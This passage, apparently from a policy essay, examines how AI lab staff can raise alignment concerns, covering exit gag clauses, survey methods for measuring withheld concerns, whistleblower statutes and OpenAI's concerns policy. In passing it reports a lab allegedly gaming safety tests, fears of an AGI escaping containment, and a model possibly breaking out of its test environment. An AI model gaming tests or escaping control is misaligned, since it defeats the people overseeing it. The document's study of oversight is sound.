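The same post came with a list of more than 500 former OpenAI employees who might have signed the exit agreement, and a request for those free to speak to say so. At the time, only five had reported that OpenAI had released them. According to the post, the company had therefore probably not sent its release e-mails to everyone.

They were probably wrong about the scale of the problem. Kelsey Piper, whose articles had exposed the agreements, replied that she was confident OpenAI had released people widely. About half a dozen former employees she had been in touch with before the release all later told her they were free. Many others confirmed it, and nobody had contacted her to say that OpenAI had left them out. The two exceptions she knew of were people with mutual agreements and some who had signed before 2019, who had to e-mail the company and ask.

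People had various reasons for not joining the list. OpenAI had released one former employee from the ban on criticism but not from the ban on mentioning the agreement, so that person could not announce the release. The former employee wrote to OpenAI for permission and got it. Jacob Hilton, another former employee, thought that most people either wanted to avoid controversy or did not want to criticise OpenAI and so did not think their release was important. Some were still deciding what to say.

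Silence is good evidence of a gag only if a free person would very probably have spoken. Suppose that 2% of the people OpenAI had released from the ban would say so in public (an invented figure). Then 98% of them would be silent, compared with 100% of the people still under the ban. The likelihood ratio is 1.02, so readers could infer almost nothing about a person whose name was missing from the list.

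Asking people by name worked better. The post originally singled out at least nine people in AI policy or safety evaluation, and four of them soon reported that they had never signed or that OpenAI had released them. This made the remaining five's silence somewhat more informative than that of others on the list. But Hilton pointed out that people in such jobs have an extra reason to avoid criticising a particular company, because they don't want to look partisan. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released four of the five, if they had ever been under the agreement. The fifth was Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and she thought Anthropic's leaders probably had mutual agreements.

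Barnes thought other things did more than the non-disparagement clause to hold back criticism of the labs. Most of what an insider could criticise is confidential. Labs can also retaliate informally, from being less willing to collaborate on research to making life harder for the critic's friends who still work there. And many researchers would rather be neutral experts than campaigners. If she is right, OpenAI removed one of the smaller obstacles when it dropped the clause, and we should not expect a large increase in criticism to have followed.

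### What lab staff told Gladstone

Some staff who would not speak publicly talked to researchers. In March 2024, two months before Piper's articles, a company called Gladstone AI published a report that the US State Department had commissioned. Gladstone had interviewed more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic, and it quoted some of the employees' concerns without naming the speaker or the lab. *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* (Perrigo, 2024) describes the results. One person worried that their lab had what the report called a "lax approach to safety" because it did not want to slow down. Another thought their lab could not contain an artificial general intelligence that tried to escape, even though the lab expected to build one soon. A person with direct knowledge of one lab's practices believed that the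 lab was gaming safety tests.

Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, told Perrigo that many of these people had considered going public but expected to lose their influence over future decisions if they did. This is fairly good evidence that some lab employees in 2023 and early 2024 were keeping serious concerns from the public. It also shows that people can keep quiet for reasons that contract reform would not remove.

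We can't tell from the interviews how common this was. The 200 experts were not a random sample of lab staff, and many did not work at a lab. Employees with worries were presumably more eager to talk to Gladstone than those without. The report does not identify the labs, so the complaints could have come from one badly run company or from all four. It also dates from before OpenAI dropped its exit agreements and before more than a thousand lab employees signed a public letter about the pace of AI.

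To estimate what percentage of a lab's staff are keeping quiet, someone would have to ask a large share of them the same question. The simplest way is to ask, "In the past year, have you kept a concern about alignment to yourself because you feared the consequences?" But a person who is afraid to raise a concern may also be afraid to answer. Two well-known methods give respondents some protection.

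### Hiding the answer in a count

In a list experiment, nobody answers the sensitive question directly. Suppose a surveyor randomly divides 400 of a lab's staff into two groups of 200. One group gets four harmless statements, such as "I have worked for more than one AI company" and "I cycle to work". The other group gets the same four and a fifth: "In the past year I kept a concern about alignment to myself because I feared the consequences." Each person in both groups reports how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones.

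If the group with the short list reports an average of 2.10 true statements and the other group an average of 2.32, the difference must come from the extra statement, apart from chance. The estimate is that 22% of staff have withheld a concern. Someone who answers "three" hasn't revealed whether she is one of them, since any three of the five statements could be true.

The method's main weakness is that it wastes information. Most of the variation in the answers comes from the harmless statements. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 1, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

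$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{200} + \frac{1}{200}} \approx 0.20$$

The true figure could therefore be anywhere from about 2%, which would mean a few nervous people, to 42%, which would mean a serious problem. With a safety team of 40 people, split into two groups of 20, the margin of error would be about 62 percentage points, which would make the survey pointless. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take more than 6,000 respondents.

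People also have to follow the instructions. *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, 2023) cites research by others in which many people did not, and tended to cheat by giving the less sensitive answer. The problem could get worse if a company ran the survey regularly, because a manager who looks bad when the count is high can tell his staff always to give the smallest number that looks plausible.

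An older method, randomised response, has the same flaw. Each person privately rolls a die, says "yes" if it lands on 1 or 2, and otherwise answers truthfully. A "yes" could then just mean a low roll. But a frightened person may say "no" whatever the die shows. If enough people do that, the remaining "yes" answers are mostly truthful, and the die no longer protects the people who gave them.

### Letting the survey add false answers

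Boudreau and colleagues avoid this problem by having the survey system randomize the answers, so the respondent doesn't roll a die. Their method, called hard garbling, always records a "yes" as a "yes" but changes some "no" answers to "yes" at random. Even if every frightened employee says "no", the records will still contain many "yes" answers, so a recorded "yes" doesn't prove that an employee complained.

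Suppose the system flips each "no" with a probability of 0.2, and 36% of the lab's answers end up as "yes". If *t* is the share of staff who really said "yes", then

$$t + 0.2\,(1-t) = 0.36, \qquad t = \frac{0.36 - 0.2}{1 - 0.2} = 0.20$$

Out of every 100 people, 20 said "yes" and 80 said "no", and the system changed 16 of the "no" answers to "yes". A manager who gets hold of the records will see 36 names marked "yes", including 16 people who said "no".

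A recorded "yes" is therefore evidence that an employee complained, but not proof. It is five times as likely from someone who said "yes" as from someone who said "no", so it raises the chance that a given employee complained from 20% to 56%. A vindictive manager might act on that. Flipping half of the "no" answers would protect people better but make the estimate less precise.

The table compares the methods for 400 randomly chosen respondents at a lab where about one person in five has withheld a concern.

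| Method | Margin of error | What a leaked answer reveals | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | About 4 points | Everything | Frightened people say "no" |
| List experiment | About 20 points | Usually nothing | Too imprecise for most labs |
| Garbled survey | About 6 points | Grounds for suspicion, but no proof | Staff must trust the surveyor |

A garbled survey can work even for a small team. If all 40 members of a safety team answer and the system flips each "no" independently, the flipping alone creates a margin of error of about 14 points. The surveyor can reduce this to about 6 points by randomly choosing exactly eight of the 40 forms in advance and recording those as "yes" whatever the person says, because the number of automatic "yes" answers is then fixed. However, this method protects the team as a whole less well. If the records show nine "yes" answers and the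 manager knows that eight were automatic, he knows that somebody complained, though not who.

### The garment factory experiment

Boudreau and colleagues tested hard garbling at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. Interviewers from a university research institute phoned 2,245 workers outside working hours and asked whether their supervisor had threatened, physically harmed or sexually harassed them in the past year. In some versions of the survey, which were randomly assigned, the interviewer asked directly. In others, she explained that the system would record at least one in every five answers as "yes", so anyone who reported a problem would not be the only one.

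| Type of harassment | Reported when asked directly | Increase with garbling |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points |
| Physical | 1.5% | 4.4 points |
| Sexual | 1.8% | 4.8 points |

Direct questions missed roughly three-quarters of the physical and sexual harassment that workers reported when they had some cover. A company that relied on the direct survey would have thought it had only a few isolated cases. Two simpler measures did much less. Some interviewers spent extra time chatting to build trust, and some did not ask for the worker's team or supervisor. Neither measure had a clear effect on reporting of all three kinds of harassment, according to J-PAL's *A Safer Monitoring Tool to Help Workers Report Harassment in Bangladesh*. A lab should therefore not assume that staff will answer honestly just because its survey leaves off the team name.

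Victims also tended to be the only ones on their team. On teams where at least one worker had reported sexual harassment, the chance that another had too was only 8%. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a rule of waiting for a second complainant would miss most cases. Lab boards and journalists like to have a second source before acting on a complaint. That is often sensible, but it may make them miss many true complaints.

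Nobody knows the true rate of harassment at the plants, so the experiment shows that workers reported more harassment but can't directly show that the extra reports were accurate. The researchers assumed that workers would not invent harassment because reporting it carries a stigma. Boudreau and colleagues also acknowledge that interviewers told workers in the garbled version that the system made it safe to report, so some workers may have responded to that reassurance without understanding how the garbling worked.

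### Running such a survey at an AI lab

The lab's personnel department would be a poor choice to run the survey, since staff would be telling their employer that they are afraid of it. Hard garbling requires particular trust, because the respondent gives her real answer and relies on somebody else to disguise it. In Bangladesh, one interviewer understood the procedure for recording answers but did not follow it, and the researchers had to discard all 101 of her interviews. At a lab, software on the employee's own computer could do the flipping before sending anything, and a sceptical engineer could read the code.

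METR already has agreements with labs and knows the subject well, but it depends on the labs for access, and after what happened to Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's staff may be nervous about any contact with it. A university survey team would be further from the dispute and would answer to an ethics board. Whoever runs the survey should avoid storing the real answers, because a list of people with unspoken concerns could draw a subpoena like Alabama's, which demanded the names of OpenAI staff who had complained.

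A staff survey would probably need the lab's cooperation. The clothing manufacturer's leaders wanted the survey, announced it over the loudspeakers and supplied the workers' phone numbers. The researchers reached most of the people they called, and 96% of those agreed to take part. An outsider without a staff list would have to rely on volunteers, who could differ a lot from the rest of the staff. If half of a lab's staff answer and 20% of them have withheld a concern, the figure for the whole lab could be anywhere from 10% to 60%, depending on how many of the other half have also withheld one.

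Repeating the survey every few months with new random flips would expose people over time. If an employee answers "no" four times, the chance that the system automatically records "yes" every time is less than 0.2%. A manager with access to all the records could therefore be almost certain that anyone with four recorded "yes" answers had really said "yes" at least once. The system should either keep the same flips for each person or delete the names between rounds.

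False complaints are a bigger worry here than they were in Bangladesh. Reporting a concern about alignment doesn't carry the stigma that reporting did there, and an employee who wants AI development to slow down might falsely answer "yes" to embarrass the lab. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that unverifiable reports can still be used to bound how much misconduct there is, even when witnesses have different reasons to lie. But a survey of this kind would only measure what staff are willing to claim.

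If a company can block publication of a bad result, a good one is worthless as evidence, so the surveyor needs a promise in advance that the figures will be published. The figures also need a comparison, since people keep concerns to themselves in every workplace. If 20% of staff at one lab have withheld a concern, it would help to know that the figure is 8% at a rival, or 25% at an ordinary software company. Changes over time would be even more useful. If someone had surveyed OpenAI's staff in both September and November 2026, we would have a better idea of whether the October dismissals frightened them.

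Even a perfect survey would only count the people who hold something back, without revealing what they would have said. In her comment on the canary post, Barnes supported an idea of Paul Christiano's that might reveal some of it. A lab would mark certain public statements, and its employees could anonymously add caveats or contradictions that would appear next to each one. She thought this would suit a lab's promise to pause development if its models become dangerously capable before it has the right safeguards. A specific caveat could identify its author if only a few people knew the facts behind it, so staff would probably use the system for widely shared doubts.

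## What does whistleblower law protect?

Whistleblower laws protect certain reports to certain recipients, and they rarely protect an opinion as such. An engineer has a good case if her employer fires her for telling California's attorney general that it has broken a safety law. She usually has no case if she is fired for saying on a podcast that the company's approach to alignment is hopeless, even if she turns out to be right.

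The US Constitution doesn't protect an AI lab's employee from being fired for speaking out, because the First Amendment restrains governments and the labs are private employers. Most American employment is at will, so she needs a statute that forbids firing her for what she did. Each statute has its own rules about whom it covers, what they must report and whom they must tell.

British judges have used the example of a dirty hospital to distinguish information from allegations. A nurse who says that nobody has cleaned the wards for two weeks is giving information, while one who says only that the hospital is breaking its health and safety duties is making an allegation. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that an allegation can also count as information if it contains enough specific fact to point to a failing. By that standard, "our monitoring will never catch a deceptive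 model" is probably too vague, but "we ran the last four tests with the monitoring switched off" is not.

### California's two statutes

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, contains whistleblower rules written for AI labs. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or started training a model using more than $10^{26}$ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers in late January 2026, and only OpenAI was large enough for the extra duties. Other labs have probably qualified since.

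The act bars these companies from punishing a "covered employee" for two kinds of report, and from having a contract or policy that prevents such reports. Under the text published by FindLaw, she can be mistaken, but she must have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the act's transparency rules. She can tell the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

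Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. LawAI points out that neither a danger to 49 people nor a cyberattack directed by a human seems to qualify. Engineers may decide not to report a danger if they have to estimate casualties to know whether the law protects them.

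The act is also unclear about who counts as a covered employee. It defines them as staff responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. That could mean a small safety team or include everyone who works on information security, and a court may have to decide. Contractors have no protection, although labs often use them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Lawmakers removed them from the bill, according to a California Assembly analysis.

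An older statute, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, fills some of these gaps. It protects every employee who reports a violation of any law to a government agency, or to someone at the company with authority over the employee or the problem. It doesn't protect reports of dangers that break no law, so it used to be nearly useless for concerns about alignment.

SB 53 changed that by turning some safety promises into legal duties. A large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company breaks one of these rules, the older statute protects any employee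 who reports it, whether or not she works on safety. I think this protection matters more than the section on catastrophic danger, because it is much easier to show that a company broke a written promise than that its model might kill more than 50 people.

For example, the e-mails that the two OpenAI employees sent executives about poor monitoring were probably protected disclosures if OpenAI's published framework had promised that monitoring. If it hadn't, the e-mails were protected only if the two were covered employees who reasonably believed there was a catastrophic danger.

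An employee who sues under either statute can use the contributing-factor test. Under SB 53, she can also ask a judge for an order stopping the punishment while the case continues. To get this order, she has to show reasonable cause to believe that the company broke the law, and the judge must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend the order. If she wins the case, the company may have to pay her lawyers. But the state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, compared with up to $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so a large lab has more to fear from damages and publicity.

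*The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) explains that California courts also presume retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of a protected report, unless the employer can rebut that presumption. OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni about two months after he and his colleagues wrote their proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable. But the presumption applies only after a protected report, and a proposal about how the industry should build its future models doesn't accuse anyone of breaking the law.

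### New York and Illinois

New York's general whistleblower statute, section 740 of the Labor Law, is broader than California's. It covers former employees and many independent contractors. It protects reports to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the conduct is legal, and it sets no minimum number of victims. The state's RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models, takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 had no whistleblower section, but breaking the act will be illegal, so section 740 should cover employees who report violations.

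In 2025, Illinois extended its general Whistleblower Act to cover reports of substantial and specific dangers. The act also covers reports of state law violations, which should include violations of the state's frontier AI law, SB 315. These protections are of limited use because most employees of the leading American labs work in California.

### The federal bill

No federal whistleblower statute deals specifically with AI. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced one in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, according to the official record of U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). The House has a companion bill. Grassley's bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting one of these:

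- a breach of federal law connected with AI;
- a security weakness through which someone could steal AI technology;
- a company's failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security.

Under the bill, employees could report misconduct to a manager, a colleague with authority to stop it, a regulator, a law enforcement agency or any member of Congress. Being able to go to Congress would be a real gain for Californian staff, since LawAI doubts that "federal authority" in SB 53 includes its members. An employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back, with double back pay and compensation, and would usually have six years to complain. A company could not enforce an NDA against her protected disclosure or force the dispute into private arbitration. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the whistleblower scheme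 for securities fraud.

Congress has not passed the bill. Grassley tried to pass it in the Senate in late September 2026 by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, and Grassley's may have been one of them. In June, he and the Democrat Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. If neither route succeeds before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to introduce the bill again.

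Gitau and colleagues, who belong to groups that support the bill, want to change a good deal of it. They object mainly to the words "failure to appropriately respond". An employee would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and nobody knows what counts as adequate. A lab could hold a meeting about her warning and then argue that she had no protection because it had responded. They would delete the phrase and protect any report of a substantial and specific danger.

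They also point out that the bill leaves out people at outside evaluators. For example, METR hired Ryan Greenblatt to read OpenAI's logs. Someone in his position works for neither OpenAI nor one of its contractors in the ordinary sense, and might have no claim if OpenAI retaliated. Gitau and colleagues would cover anyone who has access to a company's non-public systems under a written agreement.

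The bill may also leave lost equity uncompensated, because courts disagree about whether back pay includes shares that have not yet vested. Self-reported figures put the median Anthropic engineer's pay at about $557,000 a year, roughly half of it in equity. If a court doubled only the salary half, an engineer who spent a year out of work would receive about $557,000, the same as she would have earned in her job, and nothing for any rise in the value of the shares. Staff on work visas may also have to leave the country if they are dismissed, and the bill does not address that.

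Gitau and colleagues also want fines of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue, and criminal penalties for managers who deliberately retaliate. Revenue-based fines would make sense, because a fixed sum that would ruin a small company is trivial to OpenAI. Criminal penalties seem less wise, because managers who risked prison might avoid writing anything about an employee they considered troublesome, and written reasons are some of the best evidence of retaliation she could have.

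### Reports of lawful but dangerous conduct

The most important question about these laws is whether they should protect warnings about legal conduct. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) uses the Hugging Face breach to show why this matters. Suppose an employee had realised beforehand that OpenAI's model might break out of its test environment, and had told a government body. It is unclear whether any law would have protected her, because she might not have been able to name a law the company was breaking.

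An employer could reply that "danger" has no clear limit in this industry. Some lab employees publicly put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. If that belief makes a report protected, a company can hardly discipline employees who hold it for reporting almost any fact about a new model.

However, American law has used the same standard for civil servants for decades, and the courts have given it limits. The leading case concerned Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, who told The Washington Post in 2003 that too few officers were on patrol and that the public was at risk. The government dismissed her. A federal appeals court set out what to look at: how likely the harm is, how soon it may come, and how bad it would be. In 2010 it ruled that her warnings were protected. (Civil servants can often take such warnings to the press, which the laws and bills for AI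 staff do not allow.)

A prediction that alignment methods will fail when someone builds superintelligence meets the first two of these poorly, since experts disagree about the likelihood and the date is unknown. A warning that next week's training run will give an unmonitored model access to the internet meets them much better. The standard would therefore protect many safety reports without protecting general pessimism, so the employer's objection is weaker than it looks. But people whose concerns are long-term, including many alignment researchers, would get little from the reform.

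### If Congress overrides the states

Congress might replace state AI safety laws with a federal one, which is known as pre-emption. In June 2026 House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would bar states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but would leave alone general laws on subjects such as privacy and consumer protection. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) cites Trahan's office as saying that a related bill, the FRONTIER Act, would federalise the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic circulated its own draft bill, which would have barred states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, according to Wiblin, who strongly opposes it. Anthropic has said it will rewrite the pre-emption language.

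General whistleblower statutes such as section 1102.5 would probably survive federal pre-emption, because they are not about AI. But they protect reports of lawbreaking, and pre-emption could abolish the state laws that a lab might break, such as SB 53's transparency rules. SB 53's protection for reports of catastrophic danger doesn't depend on those rules, and whether it survived would depend on the wording of the federal law. Whether staff lost protection overall would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. The Great American AI Act contains whistleblower protections of its own.

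Pre-emption of this kind became less likely in November, when Democrats won both houses of Congress. By the start of December, Trahan was reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws weaker than the federal one, according to a Politico report summarised in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes the scope and timing of any law as uncertain under a Republican president and a Democratic Congress.

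### Britain and the European Union

European laws go further than American ones in one important respect, because they sometimes protect people who go public.

The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of certain EU laws that they learn about through their work. Those laws have included the EU's AI Act since 2 August 2026. The directive covers employees, former employees, contractors, shareholders and job applicants, as well as colleagues and relatives who might face retaliation because of the report. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority, such as the EU's AI Office, which runs a channel for these reports. If the employer then punishes someone, it has to prove that it had another reason, and no agreement can waive these rights.

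A whistleblower can also go to the public if she has reported to an authority and it has not taken proper action within the time limit, usually three months. She can go public immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe that the public interest is in imminent or obvious danger, or that the authority would not deal with the problem. In either case, she must be reporting an actual or likely breach. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and an engineer might argue that a hopeless alignment plan breaches that duty. She would need facts to support this, and how much the duty requires is still largely untested. Member states enforce the directive through their own employment laws, so an engineer in Dublin can rely on it much more easily than one in San Francisco.

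To be protected under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker must reasonably believe that her disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show one of several failures, including crimes, breaches of legal duties and dangers to anyone's health or safety. The danger need not involve anything illegal, and the failure can happen in another country. She can tell her employer, a lawyer or the official regulator for the subject. If she tells anyone else, such as a journalist, she must also believe that the information is substantially true, must not be acting for personal gain, and must normally have raised the matter before or have good reason to fear retaliation or a cover-up. The disclosure must also be reasonable in the circumstances. If her employer dismisses her for a protected disclosure, the dismissal is automatically unfair and there is no cap on compensation. Britain has no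 single AI regulator, so an alignment researcher in London may not know which regulator to tell.

### What limits a gag clause?

Section 43J of the same British act stops Google DeepMind's lifelong ban on criticism from blocking protected disclosures, according to IBTimes UK. Andreas Kirsch found no such exception in the clause, but it applies whether or not the contract mentions it. A DeepMind engineer who reads only her contract will not learn that. The section does not affect the rest of the clause, so it would not help her if she simply said that Google's safety research was poor.

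The strongest US rule against gag clauses is Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. The rule forbids impeding anyone from telling the SEC about a possible breach of securities law, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against a company because of an agreement's wording alone. In 2015 it fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a confidentiality statement, although it knew of no one the statement had silenced. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private company, $225,000 over its severance agreements.

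OpenAI employees complained to the SEC under this rule in 2024, and the complaint became public that July. They said OpenAI's agreements required staff to give up their right to a whistleblower reward and to get the company's consent before disclosing information to federal authorities. They also said the ban on criticism had no exception for reports to the SEC. If so, the agreements look worse than KBR's statement. No penalty against OpenAI over the complaint is publicly known. This is weak evidence about the complaint's merits, because the SEC rarely announces that it has dropped a matter, and OpenAI had already released most former staff from the ban on criticism.

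Even a successful complaint would have freed staff to talk only to the SEC, and only about possible violations of securities law. An alignment concern qualifies if, for example, a lab falsely tells investors that it monitors its models. More concerns will qualify as labs sell shares to the public, because public companies have to describe their risks to investors in detail.

American labour law protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, even if they have no union. It does not cover managers or supervisors. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled in *McLaren Macomb* that an employer breaks the law merely by offering ordinary staff a severance agreement with a broad ban on criticism. An appeals court upheld the result in 2024 on narrower grounds, and in 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew the guidance on how its offices should apply the ruling.

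The bigger difficulty is that alignment is usually not a working condition. In a 1953 case, technicians in a contract dispute with a television station handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of its programmes but did not mention the dispute. The Supreme Court ruled that the station could dismiss them. In 2004 the board ruled that nursing home staff who had reported dangerous heat to a state hotline were not protected, because they had acted out of concern for the residents and not over their own working conditions. Alignment researchers who warn about danger to the public are in a similar position. They would have a stronger claim if they complained together about something that affected them at work, such as a ban on discussing why three colleagues had lost their jobs.

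California restricts gag clauses further. Since 2022, employers there may not use a non-disparagement clause to stop staff from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace, and an exit agreement with such a clause must state this. Departing employees must also have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. That is usually a week, so OpenAI's seven-day deadline may have met the legal minimum. But the limit on non-disparagement clauses also covers only disclosures of unlawful acts, so it would not have freed anyone to say that OpenAI was reckless.

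Another California law may come closest to protecting an opinion. Sections 1101 and 1102 of the Labor Code forbid employers to control their employees' political activities, and in 1979 the state's supreme court interpreted "political" to include campaigning for a cause. An engineer who signed a letter calling for a law to slow AI development could try to rely on these sections. Her case would be weaker if she had criticised her employer's methods without calling for political change.

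### One engineer, three acts

Suppose an engineer tests models at a large frontier developer in San Francisco. In its published safety framework, the company promises to monitor its models during dangerous tests. She thinks the company's alignment plan is bad, and over one month she does three things about it.

**She says on a podcast that the plan will fail.** No American whistleblower statute covers her, because a podcast audience is not an authorised recipient and she has reported no breach. Labour law probably does not help either, since she spoke alone and about the company's product. In Dublin or London she could lawfully go public in some circumstances, but only with information about a breach or danger, and a bare prediction contains very little such information. If she also revealed that monitoring had been off for a month, she would have a better claim in Europe but still none in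 California, where she might also have broken her NDA.

**She tells the attorney general that the promised monitoring was absent.** The Californian laws are meant for this case. They required the company to follow its published framework, so she is reporting a breach of the law, and section 1102.5 protects every employee who does that. She needs reasonable grounds, but she does not have to show that anyone was in danger. If she has to include trade secrets, a federal statute gives her immunity for disclosing them in confidence to a government official to report a suspected breach of law. The federal bill, as drafted, would help her less. SB 53 is a state law, so she would have to show that the company had also broken a federal rule or had failed to deal with a specific danger.

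**She sends an outside researcher a proposal for a better plan, after removing the company's secrets.** This resembles what Balesni says he did, except that he says OpenAI had authorised the contact. No American whistleblower law applies, because the researcher is neither a government official nor a manager. She may not have broken her NDA, since she removed the secrets. But her employment is at will, so if the company fires her, having kept to the NDA would not by itself give her a legal claim. European whistleblower law would help her little more, because a proposal reports no wrongdoing, although employees there have stronger general protection against unfair dismissal.

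| Law | Podcast | Attorney general or regulator | Outside researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No | Yes | No |
| Federal bill, if passed | No | Only with a federal breach or an unaddressed danger | No |
| EU directive | Very unlikely | Yes, if the AI Act required the monitoring | Very unlikely |
| UK law | Very unlikely | Probably, if the regulator covers the subject | Very unlikely |
| US labour law | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

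The order of events could also matter. If the company dismissed her a week after the podcast and three weeks after her report to the attorney general, she would be within California's 90 days, and the company would have to show that the podcast or the e-mail was the real reason. It might succeed, because a protected report does not excuse an employee's other conduct. SB 53 expressly lets a company discipline her for conduct unrelated to her claim, even while a court order protects her.

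### The case for keeping reports in official channels

Companies have good reasons to want disclosures to go to a regulator rather than to the public. A description of how a lab monitors its models may help someone evade the monitoring. Foreign governments try to steal model designs, and a competitor may learn a lot by combining a document that seems harmless to one researcher with others. Officials at a regulator have legal duties of confidence and can ask the company for its side of the story before anyone acts. An employee can't take back a public disclosure if she turns out to have misunderstood what she saw.

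This is a strong case for limiting who may receive secrets, but only if the official recipients can act on them. LawAI points out that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene over a danger that breaks no law, and that the state office which receives incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. An engineer could therefore follow every rule and keep her job, yet the dangerous test could still go ahead. Gitau and colleagues want American law to protect public disclosure where official reports have failed or would be futile, or where the danger is serious and imminent, with an exception for classified information. Their proposal resembles the EU's rule.

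Neither the podcast nor the proposal revealed a secret, so confidentiality does not justify punishing the engineer for either. Whistleblower law still does not protect her, because legislators wrote it to get wrongdoing reported to officials, and a belief that an alignment plan will fail is not a report of wrongdoing. American lab employees who voice such opinions have to rely mostly on their employers' promises for protection.

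## What do the companies' own policies on raising concerns promise?

In writing, OpenAI promises its staff more protection than American law does. Under its Raising Concerns Policy, issued in January, employees can report a danger that breaks no law, and OpenAI (2026) promises not to punish them for it. However, the promise covers only reports made to certain recipients, and OpenAI handles safety concerns much less formally than accusations of fraud.

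### What OpenAI counts as a concern

OpenAI defines an "AI safety concern" as any good-faith concern that its products, models or services could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include breaches of the Preparedness Framework, weak monitoring, and "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes". An engineer, contractor or intern who thinks the company's alignment plan will fail could therefore say so under this policy.

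The version that OpenAI (2024) published in October 2024 was much narrower. A safety problem counted only if it involved a violation of a law, a regulation or a company policy. OpenAI treated objections to a launch or to the direction of research as complaints about business decisions and referred them to the team responsible for the subject, which might well be the team the complaint was about.

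OpenAI still wants people to try ordinary discussion first. In its 2026 policy, it asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether their colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and real debate, and adds that "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". This is sensible advice at a company that makes hundreds of contested decisions a year, but a manager could also use it to justify hearing objections and changing nothing.

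### Two procedures

The policy sets out separate procedures for misconduct and for safety.

| | Misconduct | AI safety concern |
|---|---|---|
| Where staff can take it | A manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, the security investigators or the anonymous Integrity Line | Normal discussion, then Compliance or the Integrity Line |
| Who examines it | An investigation team, after a check for conflicts of interest | Compliance, with experts on the subject |
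| What they try to find out | Whether someone broke a law or policy | Whether the right people decided, with enough information |
| Timing | Acknowledgement within two business days and an update within 30 days, in normal circumstances | No deadline, but a notice when the review ends |
| Later check for retaliation | Possibly, 30 to 45 days after the case closes | None mentioned |

The result of a review can depend on what the reviewers try to find out. Suppose the two employees who e-mailed OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring had then gone to Compliance. The executives had authority over the tests, had read the warning and had given a reason for going ahead. Compliance could have concluded that the right people had made the decision, and closed the matter without anyone asking whether the monitoring was good enough.

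Compliance can also send a concern to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, but it doesn't have to. OpenAI states that the process is not a formal investigation. This is defensible, because most compliance staff are not qualified to judge whether an alignment method works, and checking who made a decision, and on what information, may be the most they can do well. But unless they pass the concern up, nobody independent of the decision has to judge whether the employee was right.

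The missing deadline may matter less than it seems, because California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send monthly updates to covered employees who anonymously report a catastrophic danger.

### Anonymity, retaliation and outsiders

OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify anonymous users of the Integrity Line. The 2024 policy also prohibited staff from trying to find out who had made an anonymous report. The main text of the 2026 version omits this prohibition, although OpenAI still promises to respect requests for anonymity.

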